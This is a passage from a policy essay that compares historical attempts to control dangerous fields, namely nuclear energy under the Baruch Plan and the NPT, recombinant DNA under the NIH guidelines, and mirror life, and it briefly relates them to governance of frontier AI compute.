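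Rivalry between nations made this worse, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, even if it had signed the treaty in good faith. Barnard and colleagues therefore thought that no amount of technical skill could make inspection sufficient while nations were free to do the dangerous work themselves. They still considered inspection a vital part of any system, but wanted to give inspectors much less to look for.

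These were predictions, since nobody had yet tried to inspect a nuclear industry. The technical arguments came from people who knew the American plants well. The claims about fear and suspicion, which the consultants considered more important, were political judgements.

### Drawing the line at uranium

The 1946 plan was to transfer the dangerous activities from nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever they planned to do with the ore, so the mine itself would serve as a warning. Nobody would have to prove what the accused intended, as they must for offences defined by purpose, such as the one in the American biological weapons statute of 1989.

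The plan had to define what the authority would control, and the physics of chain reactions made that unusually easy. In a chain reaction, a particle called a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. Uranium is the only substance that can sustain such a reaction and occurs in nature in significant quantities. Thorium, another heavy metal, can be converted into an atomic explosive, but this requires a fairly large amount of uranium. Full control of uranium would have been enough in principle, but Barnard and colleagues included thorium in case some uranium escaped control. Rich deposits of both metals occur only under special geological conditions, and neither metal had much commercial use. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could be extracted from clay or iron.

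The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called a nuclear activity dangerous if it solved any one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough fissionable material of the right quality, or turning that material into a weapon. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though a miner would still need factories and a weapons laboratory to make a bomb.

| Reserved for the authority | Open to nations and private bodies, mostly under licence |
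|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine, science and industry |
| Increasing the share of uranium-235 in uranium (enrichment) | Small research reactors that use denatured fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Power reactors that use denatured fuel and cannot make more |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other research |

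Denatured fuel contains an added substance that makes it unsuitable for a bomb but leaves it usable in a reactor. Removing the substance would take complicated equipment and considerable skill. Power reactors were the most doubtful of the activities classed as safe. A nation that diverted a reactor's fuel would have to shut the reactor down, clean and separate the fuel, and build a weapons plant. Barnard and colleagues estimated that this might take two or three years and yield only a few weapons.

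The safe reactors depended on the dangerous ones for fuel. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so around half of all atomic power would have been under an international monopoly. This would have closed a large part of the industry to private firms, but it was much less restrictive than a ban on the whole field.

The plan also depended on the scale of the work needed to make a bomb. The American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The consultants thought that a secret programme large enough to be a threat, from mine to bomb, would be impossible to hide. Competent scientists around the world already knew most of the basic science, so the consultants did not count on a shortage of experts. They hoped that regular contact between the authority's scientists and those in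 national laboratories would make secret work easier to notice.

They recognised that the size of the plants was "not a law of nature", and they were right to be cautious. Later enrichment plants used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that need far less electricity and fit into much smaller buildings. Uranium-235 is still scarce in natural uranium, but a plant that concentrates it is now easier to hide.

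### An inspector that also owns the plants

The authority was meant to learn about the field by working in it. It would survey the world's uranium, own or lease the deposits, run the mines and production plants, and do its own research on explosives. Since it would also own the fuel in the licensed reactors, it could make a right of entry a condition of each lease. Its engineers would see what was going on when they visited to give technical advice. If the authority suspected secret work somewhere it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to the International Court and ask the court to request access.

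Barnard and colleagues wanted the same organisation to develop atomic energy and guard against its misuse. They thought that a body that only policed the technology would soon fall behind it, and that one that owned the plants could choose designs that were easy to check. But this arrangement has a weakness that critics later found in biology, where agencies that sponsor risky research also judge its risks. An authority that sold power and promoted reactors would have had reasons to decide that a profitable design was safe. Barnard and colleagues proposed that a United Nations body oversee the authority, but left the details for later.

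The 1946 plan would spread the authority's plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar facilities within their own borders. The authority was not expected to defend its plants against the host country, so the plan was mainly a way to get a clear warning in time to respond.

This safeguard had a serious drawback, because it would have put plants capable of making bomb material in countries that had none. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized one of the authority's plants, and perhaps much less if it had prepared secretly. Although the plan made a violation more obvious, it could have left other countries less time to react.

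### The Baruch Plan and the argument over who would go first

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman chose Baruch, an elderly adviser to earlier presidents, partly because he trusted him to defend American interests. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept most of the consultants' scheme but softened international ownership of dangerous activities to "managerial control or ownership". It also added penalties, which nations would set in advance, for having a bomb, making or holding material for one, seizing or interfering with the authority's property, and running dangerous projects without a licence.

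Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could veto such penalties. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to protect itself after breaking the agreement, because a debate in the Council might use up the time between the discovery of a violation and the first bomb.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with a different kind of treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). It would ban the making and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing ones, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). Gromyko wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances", as quoted in the New Zealand newspaper *Press* (*Russian Views on Atomic Energy*,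 1946). In July he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. He expected the Security Council to impose sanctions on violators if necessary, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. With the veto in place, the Council could not have imposed them on the Soviet Union or the United States.

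At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko argued that the American proposals were designed to give one country a monopoly. He said they postponed the ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, because nations would first have to work out and set up a whole system of control. He pointed out that nations had already banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. His government was willing to keep discussing control, but it wanted the ban first.

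The order of the steps mattered because each side's preference left the other exposed. In the American version, the Soviet Union would open its territory to geological surveys and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Acheson's committee had stated that the plan did not require the United States to stop making them at the outset. In the Soviet version, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Barnard and colleagues had treated the timetable as a matter for negotiators, separate from whether the system would work once it was running, but it was the main question for the two governments.

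The Soviet Union abstained when the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan at the end of December 1946. *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's information office (OSTI), calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. It attributes the failure to both sides. The Americans had rapidly demobilised their conventional forces, believed Soviet troops threatened Europe and would not give up the bomb without adequate controls. The Soviet leaders would not give up the veto and were rushing to build a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

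Baruch's demand about the veto gave the Soviet Union a principled reason to refuse, and it may have been worth little in practice. If a great power had seized the plants on its territory, the other powers would have had to decide whether to threaten war, with or without a vote. But a more tactful proposal might have failed too. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

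### A state monopoly inside the United States

Congress found it much easier to bind everyone inside one country. Its *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the United States. The Commission also had to own every plant that produced such material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private owners received compensation. Nobody could transfer or export mined uranium or thorium without a licence, unless the quantity was unimportant.

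These rules applied to universities, companies and individuals, regardless of who funded their work. The Act also prohibited people from producing fissionable material outside the United States, directly or indirectly, so a company could not avoid the monopoly by building a plant abroad.

Like the international plan, the Act left room for safer work. It directed the Commission to distribute enough material for widespread independent research, as long as no applicant received enough to build a weapon. Doctors could obtain material for treatment, and the Commission could license industrial uses after reporting on them to Congress.

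Barnard and colleagues wanted the international authority's scientists to share information and expected that there would eventually be no atomic secrets. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress instead created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, without an official having to classify it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that it could safely be published. The definition made no exception for discoveries that scientists made without government help.

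The maximum penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States was death. Congress also prohibited sharing information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Act carried over the comprehensive secrecy controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

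Congress soon loosened this monopoly. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some restricted data to go to other nations, and *Public Law 703* (1954) replaced the original Act with one that let private companies own reactors and provided for construction permits, licences and judicial review. The Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. By then, combining the two roles, as the consultants had recommended for an international authority, had lost credibility in the United States.

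The Act covered everybody in the United States but could not restrain foreign governments, and it inevitably helped the American government keep its lead. Congress provided that a later treaty would override the Act wherever the two conflicted, but no treaty like the one Baruch proposed ever followed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states eventually accepted, was closer to the system the consultants had rejected. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

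Parties without weapons must also accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded within the United Nations system in 1957. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its accounts against what they can count, weigh and measure. Seals and cameras help them notice if anyone moves material between visits. The five recognised powers don't have to accept safeguards on their weapons programmes, though they have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. The treaty is partly actor-based, because a state's duties depend on whether it tested a bomb before a certain date.

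Checking declared material may not reveal undeclared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but states may choose whether to accept it.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not officially acknowledge its arsenal. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built a few bombs but dismantled them before joining.

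Events in Iran in 2025 showed how much safeguards depend on a state's cooperation. The agency's board found in June that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The agency later estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% uranium-235, most of the way to weapons grade. In November the agency's inspectors still could not verify what had happened to that uranium.

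### How well the case supports a field-wide rule

Barnard and colleagues would probably have recognised the problem in Iran's case. Iran ran an enrichment plant that it described as peaceful, other nations doubted its intentions, and inspectors could not settle the question before some of those nations used force. The 1946 plan would have made the plant illegal from the day construction began.

The consultants were too pessimistic about inspection overall, though. They called its prospects "hopeless" if nations carried on the dangerous activities themselves. Nations have done so for eighty years, and most of those with the industry to build a bomb have not built one. The treaty is not the only reason, since some governments rely on an ally's weapons for protection and others may never have wanted their own. But the treaty has gaps and unequal duties, and nuclear weapons have still spread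 far less than the consultants' argument would suggest. That weakens the claim that partial coverage is useless, even though three of the nine nuclear powers stayed out of the treaty and built weapons.

The case most strongly supports the premise that regulators can define a dangerous field and reach the people in it. As the table shows, other fields only partly share the conditions that made this possible in nuclear energy.

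| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce input | Uranium, in few rich deposits | Weak: most agents occur in nature | Fairly strong: advanced chips from few makers |
| Few, large sites | Strong in 1946, weaker since centrifuges | Weak: a small laboratory may be enough | Strong for training the largest models, weak for running a copy |
| Something to count | Fissionable material, by weight | Weak: a sample can grow after the count | Chips, though not easily what they compute |
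| No easy copying of the dangerous thing | Strong: more bombs need more material | Weak: agents replicate | Weak: a trained model is a file |

Biology lacks most of these conditions. An inventory check can reveal a missing kilogram of plutonium, but someone could take a trace of a virus without the stock appearing incomplete. Scientists doing dangerous work are also harder to identify by their equipment, because a laboratory developing a vaccine may need much the same equipment.

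AI has more in common with nuclear energy before training begins than afterwards. A large training run needs a concentration of chips and electricity that a government could plausibly find, which is one reason some people have proposed AI treaties modelled on nuclear control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw lessons from the Baruch Plan and observe that many proposals of that period also started from the dual nature of the technology. But a chip does not show what its user intends to do with it. The consultants expected the boundary they based on uranium to hold for a decade or two, whereas a compute threshold might need revising much sooner. Once someone has copied a finished model, controlling the chips that trained it cannot bring the copy back.

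## Recombinant DNA and mirror life, two halts called by scientists

Biologists have twice asked their colleagues to stop dangerous work before any government told them to. In 1974 they called for a pause in certain recombinant DNA experiments, which several laboratories could already do. In 2024 another group asked that nobody create mirror life, a kind of organism that doesn't exist yet. With no scarce material like uranium to control, both groups had to define the danger by the experiment or its product, and at first they depended on other scientists to cooperate.

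### From a letter to federal guidelines

In the early 1970s, when recombinant DNA techniques were new, Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people, and he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues demonstrated a simple way to make bacteria copy foreign genes. Many laboratories would soon be able to run the experiment Berg had postponed, so his restraint alone would have achieved little.

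In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not have naturally. The other would put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments with other animal genes. They also asked the NIH, the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting to discuss the risks.

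The halt had no legal force, but nobody has found a laboratory that broke it. It was fairly easy to keep because it covered only a few experiments, scientists expected to reconsider it within a year, and most of the people who could do the work knew one another.

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Some participants, including Watson, now wanted to end the halt without new restrictions. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable if an experiment injured someone. In the end a large majority agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards but the most dangerous experiments should wait.

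An NIH committee spent the next sixteen months turning this agreement into detailed rules. Critics attacked an early draft as too weak, and the committee tightened it. The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

### Matching containment to estimated risk

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working practices, to P4, an isolated facility with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not live for long outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, allowed a standard laboratory strain of E. coli, which already survived poorly in the gut. EK2 required a strain so weak that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 also required animal tests to confirm that weakness.

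The riskier an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed. DNA from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with E. coli needed only P1 and EK1, because the same combinations could arise in nature anyway. DNA from adult frogs or fish generally needed P2 and EK2. For DNA from monkeys or humans, a laboratory could choose between P4 with EK2 and P3 with EK3, so a stronger biological barrier could make up for a weaker physical one.

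This ranking relied on educated guesses, because nobody had measured the risk at any level. The committee assumed that the more closely an animal was related to humans, the more likely its DNA was to contain a hidden virus that could infect people.

The NIH also barred six kinds of experiment outright:

- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens and some tumour viruses;
- deliberately copying genes for potent toxins;
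- making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species;
- releasing organisms that contained recombinant DNA into the environment;
- spreading drug resistance to microbes that did not acquire it naturally, where this could make a medicine less useful;
- growing more than ten litres of bacteria with DNA known to make harmful products.

The NIH could make exceptions to the ten-litre limit for work of direct benefit to society. The guidelines covered the whole field, but they allowed most experiments with suitable precautions and prohibited only a small number.

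### Laboratories the guidelines did not reach

The NIH's main power over a laboratory was to cut its funding. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded, but a company that used its own money could legally ignore them. The large drug companies said they would comply, and in 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme for firms to register their work. The public had no reliable way to check what other companies were doing.

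Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity*, trace American oversight of dual-use research back to this system. They defend its reliance on funding because many life scientists need government money, and a funder can review a project before it produces results that might be risky to publish. They admit that some research escapes this oversight, a gap that mattered more in the United States than in Australia, where there is less commercial research.

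In 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on one patient in Israel and another in Italy without his university's approval. The NIH took away some of his grants, a serious penalty for an academic scientist but one it could not have imposed on a privately funded doctor.

The boundary could also depend on how a researcher obtained the DNA. In 1978 a Harvard team travelled to a British military laboratory to work with the human insulin gene, because the guidelines required P4 containment. Genentech and its partner, the City of Hope medical centre, wanted to make the same harmless product but used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, so they did not need a P4 laboratory. They got bacteria to make human insulin first.

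When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings and the city council asked for a temporary halt to P3 and P4 work. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a nun, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. After more than 100 hours of meetings, the board concluded that the research could go ahead with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines, with additions, binding on every laboratory in the city.

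The ordinance covered companies as well as universities, but a laboratory could avoid it by moving across the river to Boston. It did not drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became a centre of the industry. This suggests that companies could tolerate a rule that bound everybody, though it doesn't prove that the rules attracted anyone, since Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already there.

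Several other towns passed similar rules, as did the states of New York and Maryland. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to control recombinant DNA research nationally, but none became law. Many scientists lobbied against them, and legislators disagreed about whether a national law should override stricter local ones. New evidence also made the research look safer while Congress was still debating. Britain did adopt national rules. From 1978, its health and safety regulations required anyone planning such work to notify the authorities, regardless of who funded it.

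### Relaxing the rules

Specialists in gut bacteria met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of E. coli into an epidemic disease. Scientists at the NIH then tested the fear that had started the debate by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into E. coli and feeding the bacteria to mice in a high-containment laboratory. The mice did not become infected. Meanwhile, hundreds of laboratories were using recombinant DNA techniques, with no known cases of illness.

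The NIH did not need a new law to loosen its rules on recombinant DNA. It lowered many containment requirements at the end of 1978 and continued to relax them over the next few years. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt, and in 1982 the agency replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review.

Scientists still disagree about what the episode proves. Berg considered it a success because researchers stopped when they were unsure, learned more, and resumed work with the public's confidence. Watson came to think that he and the other signatories had been wrong to raise the alarm, because the danger was imaginary and the rules wasted time. Some historians and critics think instead that the NIH relaxed the rules too readily, under pressure from scientists and a new industry, after tests that covered one virus and one weak strain of bacteria.

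The absence of accidents cannot settle the argument, because we would expect it whether the safeguards worked or were unnecessary. Parson therefore seems right to be cautious about counting the case as a success. Later experiments do suggest that the original fears were exaggerated, but nobody had done them in 1974, and a seven-month pause was a small sacrifice for finding out how to do the work more safely. The strictest containment rules of 1976, some of which lasted for several years, are harder to justify.

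### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds proteins from "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA and RNA from "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and this would require reversing a vast number of molecules at once. Scientists might eventually make one in a laboratory.

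According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a group of scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have a built-in immunity to attack from normal life. Nobody examined the risk in detail for decades, and some researchers wanted to make such organisms. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars for a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* recounts.

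Some recipients of that grant later changed their minds and were among the 38 scientists, working in nine countries, who published a warning in December 2024. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that mirror bacteria could cause unprecedented harm and that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. Most of the 38 had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

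The scientists worry that immune systems might not detect mirror bacteria, because living things recognise and attack one another largely by shape. An immune cell detects a bacterium when molecules on the two cells fit together, and a mirror molecule may not fit, just as a left hand does not fit a right-handed glove. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut up, a step that helps the immune system respond to an intruder, and they did not reliably trigger antibody production.

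Ordinary bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that it would not clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply and kill the host even without any special ability to cause disease. Many animals and plants might be vulnerable too, since their immune defences also rely on recognising molecular shapes.

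Mirror bacteria might also escape the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce might not work on them. They could then spread like an invasive species. The scientists could not rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria lethally infected a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

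The scientists who called for a halt to mirror life did not think containment would make the work acceptable. Laboratories have accidents, and bacteria designed to survive only in a laboratory might evolve to live outside it, or somebody might remove the safeguard. If the bacteria spread, doctors might be able to treat some patients but could not protect whole ecosystems such as forests and oceans.

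The scientists asked for several restrictions:

- nobody should be permitted to do research with the aim of creating mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards;
- funders should announce that they will not pay for such research;
- governments and scientists should prevent the production of a complete mirror genome, a full set of mirror proteins, or anything equivalent;
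- governments should consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror ingredients and passing further laws.

They also wanted regular reviews of these measures as the science changes. They proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror proteins or strands of mirror DNA and RNA for other purposes, and they wanted most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

### Doubts about the danger

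Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the case that one would be dangerous is inferred from experiments on mirror molecules and knowledge of ordinary bacteria. Asimov Press points out that the roughly 300-page technical report behind the *Science* article uses words such as "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. This hedging is honest, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

The reversed shape that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it less harmful by preventing it from invading its host's cells. Experts raised this possibility in January 2025 at a meeting chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, and said that nobody knows how far it would offset the bacterium's ability to evade the immune system. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises the meeting, which included two of the scientists who signed the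 *Science* warning.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Natural environments contain less food that they could use. Other scientists have suggested that the immune system might recognise the mirror versions of some sugars. David Bikard, who heads synthetic biology at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, thinks current data indicate that a mirror bacterium could survive outside the lab, but he acknowledges that our environment might be toxic to it.

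These objections show that the worst case is far from certain, but they do less to show that the risk is small enough to accept. A mirror bacterium could do great harm if it did well only in some places, such as the tissues of an animal that could not fight it off, even if ordinary bacteria outcompeted it elsewhere. Adamala and colleagues admit that it would be worse at obtaining some nutrients, but argue that the lack of predators might make up for this.

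Ellington also objects to the timing of the warning, which he compares to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. He worries that governments will respond by restricting useful research. The transistor comparison is not very close, because the transistor had enormous benefits that nothing else could provide, whereas the uses proposed for mirror organisms are few and mostly have alternatives. His worry about governments is more convincing, since the recombinant DNA rules were at first stricter than later evidence justified.

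### The line between molecules and cells

Two drugs already on the market, degarelix and difelikefalin, consist largely of mirror amino acids, according to the Institut Pasteur. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking down mirror molecules, so a drug made from them can last longer. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, so an accident with one would normally stay limited. This is why nearly everyone who supports a prohibition wants it to cover self-replicating organisms but not molecules.

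The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also distinguishes mirror molecules from mirror life. It says that mirror molecules are not a focus of concern, though they may not be free of risk. *Mirror Life* (March 2026), a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high.

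A ban on only the finished organism would take effect very late, because someone might already have made everything needed to create it. Regulators would probably have to stop the work at an earlier stage, and scientists disagree about which one. The table compares the main possibilities.

| Where the line falls | What it would stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror cell that can copy itself | Only the organism | Comes at the last moment |
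| A complete set of mirror genes or proteins | The organism and its most important precursors | Someone must decide what counts as complete or equivalent |
| A mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins | The organism and a possible way to make useful molecules | Restricts work that laboratories are already doing |
| Mirror DNA above a certain length | Long strands, whatever their purpose | Could affect harmless uses such as data storage |
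| All mirror-image research | Everything, including new drugs | Gives up the known benefits |

Adamala and colleagues draw the line at a complete set of genes or proteins. WHO reports that some scientists consider the ribosome a red line. Participants in the British meeting suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA, but warned that this could interfere with storing data in long strands. They opposed a ban on all research because it would leave Britain less able to manage the risks or benefit from the work.

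The ribosome is a difficult case because Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build a mirror version of it. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, called for scientists to bridge their differences. He regards mirror organisms as far beyond present science, and he and others think a broad moratorium on early-stage research would be premature, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He hopes mirror enzymes might one day break down plastics, among other uses.

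Zhu also thinks the usual line misses some risks. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* quotes his warning that mirror molecules could themselves be toxic, or so useful that they become pollutants. He would prefer guidelines that apply to synthetic biological products whether or not their molecules are mirrored. Such guidelines would avoid singling out one technology, but they would also cover a lot more ordinary research, most of it without the special danger that mirror bacteria might pose.

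How much a ban on mirror bacteria would hold back medicine depends partly on how well chemists can make mirror molecules without them, which is unsettled. Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria aren't needed to make these molecules, and WHO expects chemical methods to be able to produce enough for medical needs. The British experts were less optimistic and said that chemical synthesis cannot yet produce some promising molecules at scale. If that remains true, banning mirror bacteria would mean giving up some medicines, at least for a time. A ban on mirror ribosomes could mean giving up more, because it might remove one of the alternatives to using mirror bacteria.

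### Meetings, statements and the first rules

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, and 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement agreeing with the warning. In June the Institut Pasteur held the first international conference on mirror life, where scientists and ethicists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms and that funders should not support attempts to do so. Later meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies discussed how to govern the steps leading towards mirror bacteria.

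UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety did not go as far, but it accepted that mirror bacteria could pose serious risks and asked for a broad debate. In February 2026 a Chinese and an American policy organisation jointly called for national and international frameworks against mirror life.

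Two private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror organisms. These funding conditions have the same gap that the NIH guidelines had. The United States has also included mirror organisms in its 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research.

The debate continued in the autumn of 2026. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on a Russian-language news site, reports that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. It also describes a strategy for preventing anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, which the research organisation RAND published in July.

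The agreement is impressive but less independent than the number of statements suggests. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund helped organise the Paris conference and asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. WHO relies heavily on the *Science* article for its account of the danger. Many experts have therefore accepted one analysis rather than reaching the same conclusion separately.

Several people involved doubt that scientists should regulate mirror life research alone. Hervé Chneiweiss, who chairs the ethics committee of the French medical research institute Inserm, called the mirror life discussions the second major instance of self-regulation by scientists, after Asilomar. The Institut Pasteur says many scientists consider self-regulation insufficient and want formal rules. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, Stanford Law School bioethicist Henry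 Greely asked how research could actually be stopped, but offered no sure method.

### Stopping work that has not begun

The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments affected scientists who already had grants, students and half-finished projects. They gave up experiments they could have done that week, in a field that soon produced valuable medicines. A halt to mirror life interrupts far less work. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* reports that its authors know of no scientist who still aims to create it in the long term. Researchers who make mirror molecules can continue, provided the limit stays where Adamala and colleagues set it.

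Halting work on mirror organisms could mean losing benefits that nobody can yet foresee. Few people in 1974 would have predicted that bacteria would make insulin within four years. But supporters of mirror organisms have mostly proposed using them to make molecules, so a better chemical process would provide much of the same benefit.

The halt also depends on fewer people now than it will later. Suppose each group capable of creating a mirror bacterium independently has a 1% chance of ignoring the halt. With five such groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 5%. With 500, it is more than 99%. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns in its brief that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would increase the number of people who might try.

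The scientists who once wanted to create mirror life have mostly agreed not to, but they cannot commit researchers who have not started their careers yet. The 1974 halt did not have to outlast the careers of the scientists who called it. A prohibition on mirror life would, and by then the necessary skills might be common and a young scientist might find the warning old-fashioned. Voluntary restraint is probably enough for the next few years. A law that binds every laboratory would be much more useful later, but it would be easier to pass before anyone has a career or a company that depends on the work.

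Such a law would also be hard to lift if it turned out to be a mistake. NIH scientists could feed altered bacteria to mice and relax the guidelines when the mice stayed healthy, but an equivalent test for mirror bacteria would require making one first. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, objects that creating the organisms to study them would turn a hypothetical danger into a real one.

Safer experiments could answer part of the question. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or put ordinary bacteria in an artificial environment of mirror molecules. By symmetry, the bacteria would face some of the difficulties that mirror bacteria would face in the natural world. If they consistently starved, Ellington's view would look much stronger. But no laboratory experiment could reproduce every soil, animal and ocean that a mirror bacterium might reach, so scientists could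 spend decades arguing whether the evidence was strong enough to end the ban.

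## United States rules for dangerous pathogen research

The 2026 policy that covers mirror organisms is the latest of many American attempts to control research on dangerous pathogens. The earliest rules covered people and laboratories that kept particular pathogens. Later rules covered particular experiments with those pathogens, and the 2026 policy covers any experiment that could make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways. The rules now apply to much more research but not to many more researchers, because nearly all the rules since 2012 have been conditions of federal funding.

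### Licences to hold listed agents

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten the health of people, animals or plants, such as the coronavirus that causes SARS. It applies regardless of how the research is funded. A laboratory must register before it keeps any of these pathogens or toxins, and the government screens the staff who will have access. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

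These duties apply to private companies as well as public universities, which is unusual in this area. The United States has no overarching law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, according to *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The briefing describes the select agent programme as a partial exception.

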